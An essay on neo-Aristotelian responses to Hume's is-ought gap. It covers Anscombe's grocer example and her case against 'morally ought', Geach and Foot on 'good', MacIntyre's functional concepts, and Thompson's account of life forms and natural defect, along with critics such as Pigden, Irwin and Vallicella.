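# Neo-Aristotelian replies to the is-ought gap: Anscombe, Foot, Thompson and MacIntyre

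## What is the is-ought gap, and how did Anscombe answer it?

The is-ought gap is the claim that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do or what is good. Philosophers usually trace it to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, and it shaped much of English-language moral philosophy in the twentieth century. Four philosophers drew on Aristotle to reply that some facts already bring standards with them. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed to facts about debts and needs, Philippa Foot to human good and harm, and Alasdair MacIntyre to functions and social roles. Michael Thompson, and Foot in her later work, looked to the kind of life a species leads. A reply of this sort might show that a judgment of good or bad follows from the facts. It is harder to show that the judgment also gives someone a reason to act.

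### Hume's passage

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that writers on morals begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then pass without notice to statements that use "ought" and "ought not". He argued that because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", these writers should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Such a deduction, he wrote, "seems altogether inconceivable".

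The remark closes a longer argument that moral distinctions do not come from reason. Hume defines truth as agreement with either the relations of ideas or matters of fact, and holds that passions, choices and actions cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way. He also argues that because morals excite passions and produce or prevent actions, and reason alone does neither, the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he says, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice, until you look inside yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He also compares a child who murders a father with a sapling that overtops and destroys the oak it sprang from. Both stand in the same relations to their parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty.

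Later philosophers drew two claims from these pages. The first is the gap itself, a claim about logic, and the second is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes or prescriptions and do not state facts. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson held that to call something good is largely to express approval and invite the hearer to share it. R. M. Hare, at Oxford, held that an "ought" judgment is a kind of prescription, close to a command, which the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in a similar situation.

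A person can accept the gap without accepting non-cognitivism. G. E. Moore and other intuitionists accepted a gap and held that there are moral facts of a special kind on the "ought" side of it. Those who move from the gap to non-cognitivism reason that if "she ought to pay" goes beyond the facts of the case, and nobody can point to an additional fact, then the addition must be something other than a fact. Anscombe challenged this reasoning.

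### The grocer and the potatoes

Anscombe (1919–2001), a pupil and translator of Ludwig Wittgenstein, published two papers on the subject in January 1958. In the shorter, *On Brute Facts* (Anscombe, 1958), she imagines a customer who uses Hume's argument against her grocer. The customer says that only two sorts of statement can be true: those about how ideas are related, such as that a pound is twenty shillings, and those about matters of fact, such as that the grocer brought the potatoes. The customer tells him that "I owe you for the potatoes" is neither, and that he must not jump from an "is" to an "owes". Anscombe answers that the debt consists in nothing beyond the facts that the customer ordered the potatoes and that the grocer delivered them and sent a bill.

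Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, summarises the case and takes it one step further, which gives a ladder of four descriptions:

1. The grocer has potatoes carted to the customer's house and left there.
2. The grocer supplies the customer with potatoes.
3. The customer owes the grocer a sum of money.
4. The customer is a bilker, someone who evades her debts.

Anscombe calls the facts on one rung "brute relative to" the description on the next. In normal circumstances they make that description true, and someone who has to justify it need cite nothing further. The fact that the grocer carted the potatoes is brute relative to his having supplied them, which is itself brute relative to the debt. The debt in turn is brute relative to other descriptions, such as the customer's being solvent. The top rung requires more than the debt (for example, the customer must be dodging payment),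 but Anscombe treats it too as a plain factual description.

Anscombe agrees that the debt exists only because of institutions such as money and sale, but she treats them as the context of the debt, not as part of what it consists in. Given those institutions, the debt consists in the ordering and the delivery. "I gave someone a shilling" makes sense only where there is money, yet the sentence doesn't describe money or the country's currency. Similarly, "She owes him for the potatoes" needs buying and selling as its background but doesn't describe them. The distinction matters because a defender of Hume would like to add the institution to the argument as a premise, "people owe money for goods they have ordered and received", and then identify that premise as the hidden "ought".

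The step from one fact to the next can fail. Suppose the customer said "Send so many potatoes" and the grocer sent them with a bill, but only as a scene in an amateur film. She owes him nothing, even if she ate the potatoes afterwards because he did not care what became of them. If the grocer left the potatoes but had arranged for someone with no connection to the customer to take them away soon afterwards, he did not supply her. But a customer who loses all her goods and goes to prison through no fault of her own still owes the grocer, even though she cannot pay.

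Anscombe argues that the step cannot be repaired by listing the exceptions and adding "and none of these holds". Nobody could complete the list, because for every special context one can imagine a further context that changes its significance. If the film's makers had agreed to pay for whatever the actors ate, for example, there would be a debt after all. The only complete formula would be that supplying means leaving the potatoes in the absence of anything that would stop this from being a case of supplying, which explains nothing. This causes little difficulty in practice, because people know that the grocer has supplied the potatoes and look for an exception only when something gives them reason to. If asked when he supplied them, people would name the moment he left them, and nobody would think of adding the later moment at which he failed to have them collected.

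If the debt consists in no facts beyond the order, the delivery and the bill, then "she owes him" seems either to merely repeat that some such facts hold or to add something non-factual to them. The non-cognitivist takes the second option for "ought". But the same choice arises for "he supplied her". His supplying her consists in no facts beyond his bringing the potatoes and leaving them, yet "he supplied her" does not simply mean that he did so, and nobody supposes that it expresses an attitude towards potatoes. If going beyond the listed facts made "owes" non-factual, it would make "supplied" non-factual too.

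Anscombe's argument leaves the is-ought gap in place in one sense, since the gap concerns entailment and she says that the lower facts do not generally entail what the higher description entails. "He supplied me with potatoes" entails that the potatoes came into my possession, whereas "he had potatoes carted to my house and left there" does not, unless one adds that circumstances were normal for the supplying of goods. But she denies that this lack of entailment marks a boundary between fact and value, because it is also common in ordinary factual talk.

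In *Anscombe's Relative Bruteness*, Jacob Sparks draws a theory of moral knowledge from this relation. On his reading, the brute facts are enough to justify the further belief and to explain why it is true. An honest witness's testimony might justify believing that the debt exists, but it would not explain why the debt exists, so the testimony is not brute relative to the debt. If every moral belief had to be justified by another moral belief, philosophers would have to stop the regress with self-evident principles, moral perception, or a web of mutually supporting beliefs. Sparks thinks Anscombe avoids this choice because her chains of justification begin with beliefs that are not moral.

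### From "is" to "needs"

The longer paper adds a second transition. A plant needs a certain environment, and machinery needs oil. Anscombe takes such sentences to be plain truths about what the thing requires. The plant will not flourish without that environment, whatever the speaker wants. The everyday uses of "should" and "ought" are related to "needs" in that a machine should have oil because it runs badly without it. In *Intention*, she called "should" a "rather light word with an unlimited context of application", as Sergio Cremaschi recalls in *Anscombe on the Mesmeric Force of 'Ought'* (2017). Her examples there include athletes, who should keep in training, and meals, which ought to be punctual.

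Hume would answer that it all depends on whether you want the plant to flourish. Anscombe replies that only the judgment's effect on your conduct depends on this. Someone indifferent to the plant can correctly judge that it needs water and still leave it to die. She then reconstructs how the motivation argument came to look like an obstacle to inferring "needs" from "is". People expect a judgment that something "ought to be" to influence action, so it seems that making the judgment means granting the thing some influence over what one does. No truth about how things are has a logical claim to such influence, so it appears that no "ought" or "needs" can follow from an "is". The plant example shows that the mistake lies in equating the judgment with granting influence, because there the inference from "is" to "needs" is "not at all fishy" and the influence may be entirely missing.

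A person's own needs are more complicated, because Anscombe thinks there is some necessary connection between what you judge you need and what you want. You can fail to want a particular thing you judge you need, but you could not fail to want every such thing. She attributes this connection to the nature of wanting, and says Hume's reasoning leads people to look for it in the meaning of the word "need" instead.

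### The "ought" that Anscombe gives up

A follower of Hume might accept both transitions but object that they show only that "owes" and "needs" state facts, and that "morally ought" still can't be derived from facts. Anscombe agrees. Instead of trying to derive the moral "ought", she recommends that philosophers stop using it, along with "moral obligation", "moral duty" and "morally wrong".

Anscombe explains the moral sense of "ought" historically. Aristotle had words for particular failings, such as "unjust", but no general term for "illicit" or "wrong". Christianity, which took its ethical notions from the Torah, taught people that divine law requires the virtues, a view Anscombe calls a law conception of ethics. Over the centuries, "ought" came to mean "is obliged" or "is bound", as by a law, and to suggest a verdict. Many people later stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept using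 the word. Anscombe compares this to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal law and courts but still speaks, with feeling, of what is "criminal". A Hume who observed that society might conclude that the word got its whole meaning from a special sentiment. She thinks the real Hume found "ought" in the same condition, as a word of "mere mesmeric force".

Such a word cannot appear in the conclusion of any inference. Anscombe denies that a "morally ought" sentence can follow even from another "morally ought" sentence. "All men are φ, and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is φ" is a valid pattern only if a real predicate replaces φ, and in her view "morally ought" is not one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* contrasts her view that this part of moral talk is nonsense with J. L. Mackie's view that moral talk is false.

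Anscombe considers whether morality could still be a kind of law without a divine lawgiver. The norms of a society could take God's place, but they may be vile. She denies that legislating for oneself is really legislating, and a contract binds only those who have knowingly entered it. One might also look for norms in the virtues, on the idea that humans as a species have certain virtues just as they have a certain number of teeth, but then "norm" no longer means anything like "law". She advises asking whether an action is untruthful, unchaste or unjust, and no longer using the term "morally wrong".

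### Phillips, Pigden and Irwin

D. Z. Phillips, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein's later work, questioned how far the grocer example applies to morality. The facts can settle whether the customer owes the grocer money because the two share a practice in which nobody disputes what makes a debt. Moral disagreement often lacks this shared background. Two people may know all the same facts about a man's refusal to fight for his country, yet one calls it cowardice and the other courage.

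A defender can reply that Anscombe never claimed so much for the example. She says that whether a particular delay in paying a particular debt is unjust can be decided only "according to what's reasonable", with examples for guidance and no rule. Other cases are as clear as the debt. Having a court punish a man for something he is known not to have done is a paradigm of injustice, and anyone who disputes the description is only pretending not to know what "unjust" means. Still, the objection has some force. Sparks, who defends her, admits that it is puzzling what "institution" could lie behind words like "courageous" or "just". Convention may well license the step to "owes", but the same reasoning could show that a customer at a slave market owes a debt. If convention also licenses the step to "just", then justice is whatever a society's practice makes it. Anscombe could hardly accept that,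 since she thought so little of social norms as a source of ethics.

In *Anscombe on 'Ought'*, Charles Pigden challenges Anscombe's example of the machine that needs oil. If a neighbour's lawnmower needs oil, it does not follow that I ought to oil it, or that the neighbour ought to. He may be happy to let the lawn grow wild, or he may have hired me to cut it with my own mower. At most, a hypothetical "ought" follows: if I want to use the mower, then, other things being equal, I ought to oil it. Pigden treats bilking, or evading payment, in the same way. If the complaint against it is that it ruins one's credit, the facts support nothing stronger than "Bilk discreetly if at all!" Pigden allows that a suitable bridging premise could make the step from "is" to "owes" a strict entailment, but he thinks the result would be either another hypothetical "ought" or a report of what some society requires.

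Anscombe had already granted much of this. Right after introducing the bilker, she remarks that the description will not affect her conduct unless she wants to commit or avoid injustice. She claimed that the need and the debt are truths, and the neglected mower runs badly without oil whether or not anyone cares. Pigden's examples count against the stronger claim that such truths direct everyone's actions. Whether a person's own needs give that person reasons is a separate dispute.

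Her history is even weaker. Pigden points to British moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, such as Ralph Cudworth and Richard Price, who distinguished what is obligatory from what God commands. They were believing Christians, most of them clergymen. If "ought" had drawn its meaning from divine command, they would have been making a crude mistake about a common word, and their readers would have noticed. Anscombe also needs Hume to have lived after the law conception collapsed, although most of his acquaintances were Christians. She therefore says that Protestants had substantially given up the belief in divine law at the Reformation, and cites a decree of the Council of Trent, a Catholic body. Pigden finds British Protestants of the period saying the opposite, Price at length. His last example is Cicero, who wrote a treatise before Christianity existed on the duties a person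 has as a human being, and used a word, *turpe*, that corresponds to "morally wrong". Anscombe counts the Stoics as believers in divine law, and Cicero borrowed from them, so she has a partial reply. But the gods play almost no part in his treatise, and he says in it that they have no wrath.

Terence Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, extends the historical objection to the Middle Ages, where Anscombe's account should be strongest. Thomas Aquinas distinguished what the law compels a person to render from what a person owes out of the rightness of virtue. Francisco Suárez held that a law forbidding something bad adds an obligation to an existing duty. Even theologians who thought that nothing would be a duty without God's legislation did not treat "duty" and "commanded by God" as the same concept. If the two concepts were always distinct, the loss of belief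 in a divine lawgiver gives no reason to think that "duty" lost its meaning.

Irwin also finds problems within the argument itself. Anscombe says that a concept has survived from the age of divine law, but she also says that what survives is only a force, which would make it a different concept or none. She gives no argument that "morally ought" merely expresses something, and even if it did, it could still be intelligible, as "boo!" and "hurrah!" are. Irwin also doubts that "ought" has a special moral sense. Suppose two friends tell Albert that he ought to look after his health, one because he hopes to be a snooker champion, the other because his small children depend on him. They have told him the same thing, though they would give different reasons for it.

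On that last point, some of Anscombe's defenders are close to her critic. Katharina Nieswandt (2019), in *Review of Doyle 2018*, reads her as holding that "ought" works in moral contexts as it does anywhere else, expressing a necessity that rests either on a system of rules or on an end. Anscombe developed that idea in later papers, including her work on promising. On this reading, she is attacking a philosophers' theory that moral demands are wholly different in kind from other demands of practical reason. The reading can stand despite the failure of her historical account, but it fits poorly with the harsher passages of *Modern Moral Philosophy*, where she claims that the word itself has no content left. Her arguments about "owes" and "needs" depend on neither the history nor the attack on "ought", so Pigden's and Irwin's historical evidence does not affect them.

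The failure of the historical argument does weaken her reply, however. Anscombe could agree with Hume about "morally ought" because she took the phrase to be empty. If it has a sense after all, whether a person who owes money morally ought to pay is a real question, and the grocer example does not answer it. *Modern Moral Philosophy* sketches how someone might argue from facts to an ordinary "ought": this act is bilking, bilking is unjust, unjust acts tend to make a person bad, and human beings need to be good in order to flourish. She stands by the first two steps. For the others she sees "a huge gap, at present unfillable", until philosophers can give an account of human nature, human action, what sort of characteristic a virtue is and, above all, flourishing. Flourishing seemed to her the most doubtful of these, since it is "a bit much to swallow" that a just man who is hungry, friendless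 and in pain is flourishing.

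## Can a factual description of a watch, a farmer or an action settle whether it is good?

Anscombe thought that philosophers needed an account of human flourishing before they could argue from facts to an "ought". Her husband, Peter Geach, had already tried a more direct argument, based on the grammar of the word "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), he compared "good" with "big". A big flea is not a big animal, so "this is a big flea" doesn't split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". "Red" does split in this way. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, you can together conclude that it is a red car. You couldn't find out that it is a good car by combining observations like this. Geach called words like "big" attributive adjectives and argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so a thing can only be good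 as a thing of some kind, such as a car, a knife or a stomach.

The standard therefore depends on the noun, but Geach denies that this makes "good" ambiguous or a matter of taste. He compares it with "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. In the same way, someone who knows what a knife is can work out what a good knife is. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes that Geach uses this grammatical point against both Moore's intuitionism and the non-cognitivism of Hare and his Oxford colleagues, who thought that "good" serves mainly to commend. Geach replies that when he calls a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat, he is describing the man, not commending him. But he admits that getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder, and he doesn't try to say what a good human action is.

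### Foot on pride and hand-clasping

Foot also attacked non-cognitivism by asking what a moral judgment can be about. Stevenson had held that the connection between someone's factual beliefs and their moral attitudes is only causal. Foot (1958) reports in *Moral Arguments* that he thought a theorist who listed the "valid" inferences from facts to moral verdicts would only be listing the ones he was disposed to accept. If so, any moral dispute may break down, however good the reasons on one side look to the other. Foot called such positions the "private enterprise theory of moral criteria" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018).

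In the first half of *Moral Beliefs*, presented in 1958 and published in 1959, Foot argues that nobody is free to choose the criteria in this way. She uses pride as her model. Pride is an evaluative attitude, but a person can't be proud of just anything. Its object must be in some sense the person's own and some sort of achievement or advantage. If you are proud because you think your pumpkin won the prize, and then learn that someone else's did, you may still have a warm feeling, but you can no longer be proud of having won.

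Foot then imagines a man who says he is proud of having laid one hand on the other three times in an hour. This makes sense against a special background, such as a stroke that has made the movement hard for him. Without one, Foot says, "whatever he did feel could not logically be pride". Mason Bizri, in *Is Pride a Crown of Virtue?*, reads this as a claim about the concept of pride, not about psychology. Smiling and walking with a jaunty air are evidence of pride only because people who behave like that usually have the beliefs that pride requires. Those beliefs can be false. Someone who wrongly believes that he grew the winning pumpkin is still proud, though his pride doesn't fit the facts.

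Foot argues that "good" and "duty" have limits of the same kind. Suppose someone tells others they have a duty to clasp their hands three times an hour, and praises those who do it. He has the attitude that Stevenson and Hare describe, but Foot thinks it is logically impossible to regard the practice as morally good unless he can connect hand-clasping with human good or harm. She made a similar point about Hare's view that a person's moral principles are the universal principles he acts on. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recounts her reply that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even if someone always kept to it and expected everyone else to. In her view, a moral principle must concern human good and harm, and the person must take it seriously.

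The analogy is persuasive for hand-clasping, but less so for religious duties. People have believed they had a duty to perform gestures no more useful than hand-clasping because a god commanded it. Foot could say that obedience to the god is the special background and that believers see some great good in it. But then "human good" has to cover whatever a community treats as important, and the limit excludes much less than it first seemed to.

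Phillips and Mounce raised a related objection to Foot and to Anscombe's suggestion that people may need the virtues as plants need water. In *On Morality's having a Point* (1965), they argued that people with different moral outlooks disagree about what is good and harmful. In one of their examples, a rationalist warns of the harm that bearing many children does to a mother, while a Catholic housewife speaks of the honour a mother has in bringing children into the world. The two may agree on all the medical facts. An appeal to human good and harm can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what should count as good and harm.

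Foot's argument can survive this objection, but only in a weaker form. Both people in the example appeal to health, birth and motherhood, which are recognisable human concerns, and neither could intelligibly have appealed to hand-clasping instead. Some harms, such as a crippling injury, are also beyond serious dispute. So the facts limit what anyone can intelligibly call a moral reason, and Stevenson was wrong if he thought that attitude alone makes a judgment moral. But this limit isn't enough to derive a verdict from a particular set of facts. For example, "This will hurt him" is relevant to whether an action is wrong, but it can also be true of justified surgery.

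### MacIntyre's watch, farmer and sea-captain

MacIntyre claims that the verdict does follow in some cases. In chapter 5 of *After Virtue* (1981), he begins with an example from the logician A. N. Prior: "He is a sea-captain" entails "He ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do". The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks, so MacIntyre takes the inference to refute the general principle that no "ought" follows from an "is".

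The inference is valid regardless of what "ought" means. "He is a sea-captain, so he fears whatever every sea-captain fears" is valid for the same reason. The conclusion also doesn't specify anything the captain ought to do. To reach "He ought to see the passengers off before he leaves the ship", we need to know what sea-captains ought to do. MacIntyre might say that anyone who understands the role already knows this. A reader of the blog post *MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* objected that the argument then only moves "from 'x' to 'x'". The post's author replied that every deductive argument brings out what its premises already contain. This is a fair defence of the logic, but a follower of Hume can accept it and say that the premise was never purely factual.

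MacIntyre's examples of a watch and a farmer are more substantial, because their conclusions pass judgment on something. The argument about the watch runs as follows:

1. "Watch" is a functional concept: people define a watch partly by the purpose they expect it to serve.
2. The criteria for being a watch are therefore not independent of the criteria for being a good watch, and both sets of criteria are factual.
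3. This watch is grossly inaccurate and too heavy to carry about comfortably.
4. So this is a bad watch.

MacIntyre's farmer gets a better yield per acre than anyone else in the district, has the most effective programme of soil renewal yet known, and wins all the first prizes with his dairy herd. MacIntyre concludes from these facts that he is a good farmer, and infers that a defender of the is-ought gap must at least make an exception for functional concepts. He suggests that philosophers who applied the principle to all moral arguments took it for granted that no moral argument involves a functional concept.

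MacIntyre says that moral arguments in the classical tradition involved a functional concept, "man". Greek and medieval thinkers understood a human being as having an essential nature and purpose, so that "'man' stands to 'good man' as 'watch' stands to 'good watch'". Aristotle compared living well with playing the harp well. But MacIntyre thinks this use of "man" is far older than Aristotle and originated in social life rather than in Aristotle's biology. In the societies it came from, being a man meant filling a set of roles, such as member of a family, citizen, soldier, philosopher and servant of God, each of which had a purpose. "Man" stopped being a functional concept only when people began to think of the individual as existing before and apart from all roles. After that, according to MacIntyre, moral arguments were open to Hume's complaint.

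MacIntyre therefore offers a history of the gap as well as a counterexample to it. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, emphasises the history, according to which the distinction between fact and value is "not a timeless truth" but a product of the Enlightenment's failed attempt to justify morality. Like Anscombe's history of "ought", this may explain why a view came to seem obvious, but it can't show that the view is false. If "man" is no longer a functional concept, a follower of Hume can agree that the inference once looked valid and point out that it now needs another premise. MacIntyre must also show that people were wrong to give up the older concept.

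### Does the watch argument hide a premise?

Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, thinks the watch argument fails. He points out that "This watch is inaccurate, so it is a bad watch" is not formally valid, because it leaves out the premise that every inaccurate watch is a bad watch. MacIntyre would say that the concept of a watch supplies this premise. Vallicella answers with a dictionary definition of a watch as a portable timepiece designed for the wrist or pocket, which covers good and bad watches alike. If accuracy were part of the definition, no watch could ever need repair, because an inaccurate one would not be a watch. He accuses MacIntyre of including "good" in the definition and then deriving it in the conclusion.

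Brandon Watson replied to Vallicella in *Factual and Evaluative* (2021). He reads MacIntyre as claiming that nobody can understand what a timepiece is without some standard for keeping time, not that every watch keeps good time. He says the same of portability. A small alarm clock strapped to your wrist is portable, but less so than an ordinary wristwatch, and to that extent it is worse as a watch. If standards had nothing to do with being a timepiece, he argues, you could strap a live mouse to your wrist and call it a watch. Watson also argues that a definition can imply a standard without being an evaluation. "Watches can be evaluated according to how well they keep time" mentions evaluation, but it states a fact about watches without praising or criticising any of them.

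Watson's reply settles the point about repairs. A stopped watch is still a watch because it is still a thing for telling the time, and it needs repair because it doesn't do so. Vallicella's demand for a further premise remains, but many ordinary inferences also need one to be formally valid. "He is a bachelor, so he is unmarried" is formally valid only if one adds that bachelors are unmarried, which anyone who understands the word already knows. The premise about watches looks similar, at least if one adds "other things being equal" to allow for a watch that someone values as an heirloom. Geach had made the same point about hygrometers, which measure humidity. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't really know what "hygrometer" means.

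Vallicella can still insist that "This is a watch" is not a purely factual statement. He admits that he may be begging the question, and thinks that Aristotle and MacIntyre beg it against him. But if "watch" is not a factual word, then neither is "pump", "knife" or "farmer", and a purely factual description of the world could not use any of them. It would be simpler to give up the gap for things with functions, and then ask whether doing so matters for ethics.

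According to *Functional Words, Facts and Values* (1976), Hare suggested that conclusions such as "This is a good auger" may not be genuine evaluations. The article rejects this suggestion but allows that, if Hare were right, functional words would not threaten the separation of facts from values. On this proposal, the gap separates facts only from judgments that also guide the speaker's choices, not from every judgment that something is good.

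The farmer is a less clear-cut example than the watch. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, observes that farming involves controversial moral choices, and that conservationists, commercial farmers and neighbours may want different things from a farmer. MacIntyre's farmer renews his soil, which would please most of them. But if he got the same yields by draining a marsh that the village wanted to keep, whether he was a good farmer would depend partly on whose wishes counted.

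### Is "human being" a functional concept?

In his 1957 reply to Geach, Hare agreed that "good" is attributive (quoted in Knowles 2022, *Geach's "Good" and "Bad", Attributive After All*). But Geach had also said that a person who wants a thing of some kind will normally choose a good one. Hare concluded from this that "good" guides action, and he held that a word can guide action only if it is in some degree prescriptive.

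Pigden thinks this was a fair retort, because Geach had not explained how a description could guide anyone. Pigden's own explanation is that a good X is, roughly, one that meets the requirements on Xs to a high or satisfactory degree. A good fly-spray, for example, kills flies and doesn't harm people. This description guides those who want what fly-sprays are for. Someone with a different purpose may reasonably pick a bad specimen, since a bad breadknife might make a better murder weapon. Pigden opposes the Aristotelians and believes, with J. L. Mackie, that moral judgments are mostly false, but even he can accept that "good watch" is a factual description.

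Pigden denies that "man" works in the same way. To understand "cobbler", you have to know that cobblers are supposed to mend shoes, but you can understand what human beings are without thinking that they are supposed to do anything. Aristotle had asked whether man could lack a function when carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do the eye, the hand and the foot. Pigden answers that an organ has a function because it contributes to a larger body, and human beings are not parts of a larger organism. They would also have a purpose if a creator had designed them for one, but Pigden doesn't believe in a creator.

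The word "father" might seem to fall halfway between "cobbler" and "man". In *Goodness and Choice* (1961), Foot argued that it means more than "male parent". Suppose a language had a word for male parents, "rehtaf", and its speakers called a man a good rehtaf if he readily sacrificed his children to the god Moloch. Foot held that we could not translate "rehtaf" as "father", because a good father cares for his children as best he can. Pigden replies that we do translate the Latin *pater* as "father", although Roman fathers could execute their children or sell them into slavery. He thinks the word names both a biological relation and a social role, and that people base the role on what they already believe male parents ought to do, so the concept can't be used to prove those beliefs.

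This is a problem for MacIntyre too, since he traced the functional sense of "man" to social roles. Different societies, and different people within one society, expect different things of a man. Pigden imagines Cecil Rhodes calling someone a good man for his ruthless zeal for the British Empire. If "good man" means only that he meets Rhodes's requirements, the judgment may well be true, but it gives people who oppose the Empire's expansion no reason to admire him. If it means he meets the requirements people ought to have, then the "ought" MacIntyre hoped to derive is already among the premises.

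The difficulty is clearer with bad roles. Suppose a torturer gets whatever information his employers want, quickly and without killing his victims. By the reasoning that applied to the farmer, he is a good torturer. Geach would accept this, as he accepted good burglars, because he thinks a good torturer need not be a good man. Similarly, he says that a tennis stroke is a human act, but that a good tennis stroke is not thereby a good human act. This answer preserves the logic of "good", but it also shows how little the farmer example proves, since the facts may settle how well a person fills a role without settling whether anyone should fill it. MacIntyre's argument applies to ethics only if being human is itself something like a role that nobody can give up.

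### Practices and the return to biology

Later in *After Virtue*, MacIntyre tries to supply the missing standard without relying on Aristotle's biology. He begins with practices, his term for complex cooperative activities with goods that people can achieve only by taking part in them. Farming, chess and portrait painting are practices, but planting turnips is not. A child who plays chess only to win sweets has every reason to cheat. Once she comes to care about the particular kind of skill and imagination that chess involves, cheating deprives her of what she wants. MacIntyre argues that people need honesty, courage and justice to achieve such goods in any practice, and he initially defines the virtues by their part in achieving them.

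MacIntyre allows that there may be evil practices, but doesn't believe that torture is a practice in his sense. But torturers can have techniques, apprentices and professional pride, and if some practices are evil, a person can excel at one without doing anything good. He therefore adds that a human life has a unity, like that of a story, in which a person has to find a place for the claims of work, family and city and decide between them when they conflict. Someone might then judge that a practice has no place in a good life. But MacIntyre provisionally describes the good life as one spent seeking the good life. That may be a sensible way to describe someone who is still looking, but it gives much less guidance than "keeps accurate time" gives a watchmaker.

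In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), MacIntyre said he had been wrong to think ethics could be independent of biology. An account of the virtues has to explain how the life it recommends is possible for animals like us. We begin life helpless, often fall ill or become disabled, and usually end life dependent on others. Nobody learns to reason independently without years of care from people who can't expect an equal return. So we need virtues of giving and receiving help as well as the virtues of independent people.

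These facts suit MacIntyre's purpose better than the roles of citizen and soldier, because they also hold for someone who thinks of himself as an individual apart from all roles. Even he was once an infant. But they are not facts about what human beings are for, so the comparison with the watch no longer supports MacIntyre's argument much. He also has to say which facts about human animals set the standard, because, as Pigden points out, violence and aggression come as easily to people as love, justice and cooperation.

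## How can facts about a species show that one of its members is defective?

Michael Thompson, who studied with Foot in Los Angeles, started from Anscombe's remark in *Modern Moral Philosophy* that the number of teeth "man" has is the number for the species, not the average number that men have. As Foot explains Thompson's point in *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), very few people have 32 teeth, so "Humans have 32 teeth" can't mean that all or even most people do, but it means more than that some do. Foot and Thompson both concluded that we have a special way of talking about living things.

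### The bobcat documentary

Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, uses a nature documentary to illustrate how we describe a species. The film shows particular bobcats, including a mother with three cubs, but the narrator says that "the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs" and that the mother nurses them for several weeks. If the cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly use another family for the summer scenes, which she couldn't do in a biography of one bobcat. The narrator is describing how bobcats live, which Thompson calls their life form. He calls such sentences Aristotelian categoricals, and their standard form is "The S is (or has, or does) F". Other sentences can have the same form. "The domestic cat has three legs", said in alarm, is probably about somebody's pet.

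Thompson argues that we can't replace these sentences with any more familiar kind of generalisation. "Man sheds his teeth" doesn't mean that everyone sheds all their milk teeth, because some people keep a few. Such sentences don't describe what happens in most cases either. "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die too early to breed. Aristotelian categoricals also combine in a way that statements about majorities don't. If the S is F and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. But if six animals in ten have one feature and six have another, as few as two may have both. Combining enough true categoricals can produce a description that fits no actual member of the species.

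Perhaps the narrator means that bobcat cubs develop in a certain way "other things being equal", that is, if nothing interferes. But a cub left alone will starve, and a cub whose mother nurses it will grow. We can count her absence, rather than her nursing, as the interference only if we already know that bobcat mothers nurse their young. A mother's absence doesn't interfere with caterpillars, which feed themselves from the start. An appeal to normal conditions has a similar problem. "Water is a liquid" assumes room temperature, which is normal for us, not for water. But if bobcats breed only at certain altitudes, that is another fact about bobcats.

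The logician Gottlob Frege suggested that "The horse is a four-legged animal" might mean that all properly constituted horses are four-legged. This would suit a follower of Hume, because the factual premise would then contain a standard. Thompson replies that if "properly constituted" means meeting a vet's requirements, a horse could meet them and still lack other features that belong to "the horse". If it means being in every respect as a horse should be, there is probably no such horse. If there is none, "All properly constituted horses have six legs" is also true in Frege's logic.

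Thompson concludes that a field guide states facts, and that judgments about how an individual should be depend on those facts. The alternative is to read "the horse has four legs" as meaning that every horse ought to have four legs. But in some moods people would also agree that every cockroach ought to be killed, which is plainly a different "ought". To exclude it, one has to say that a horse ought to have four legs considering what a horse is, and this brings back the link between kind and feature that the analysis was supposed to explain.

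### Life forms and the three-legged cat

Thompson argues that measuring an individual by its kind isn't arbitrary, because we already refer to its kind when we describe it as alive. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but part of growth or self-maintenance in a human being, and examining the dividing cell won't show which it is. He also imagines sharks that live on plankton they filter from the water. They chase and swallow small fish only so that they can spew out the remains to frighten predators. Although this looks like eating, it isn't, because the fish don't nourish them. Thompson takes the point from Anscombe, who wrote that in calling something an acorn "we look to a wider context" than the acorn itself.

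Thompson accepts that if lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical copy of him, the copy would not be alive. On his view, it would have no life form, so nothing would determine whether its limbs were legs or mutilated wings. Anyone who thinks the copy would obviously breathe has a reason to doubt that every description of life depends on a life form. The cell division example is more convincing, and it shows that many such descriptions do.

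Thompson then gives a rule of inference for what he calls natural defect. Applied to a cat named Tibbles, it runs:

1. The domestic cat has four legs.
2. Tibbles is a domestic cat and does not have four legs.
3. So Tibbles is defective in that he does not have four legs.

Neither premise contains an evaluative word. The first describes a life form and the second describes Tibbles. Thompson says that what merely "ought to be" in the individual really "is" in its form. He contrasts this with a rule for oddness, under which a thing is odd if it lacks a feature most things of its sort have. What most cats are like has little bearing on Tibbles, but any description of him as a living cat already involves his life form.

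A critic could object that anyone can define a word by a rule and then draw conclusions with it. Thompson admits that "natural defect" is an artificial category, but it covers ordinary ones such as lameness, blindness and deformity, which vets don't apply as they please. So the argument does get from facts to a judgment that something is bad as a member of its kind, but not to a conclusion about what anyone should do. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, give the example "Mosquitoes ought to have mouthpieces suitable for sucking blood". This can be true, but its "ought" is not the one we use when deciding how to act, and it gives nobody a reason to help mosquitoes.

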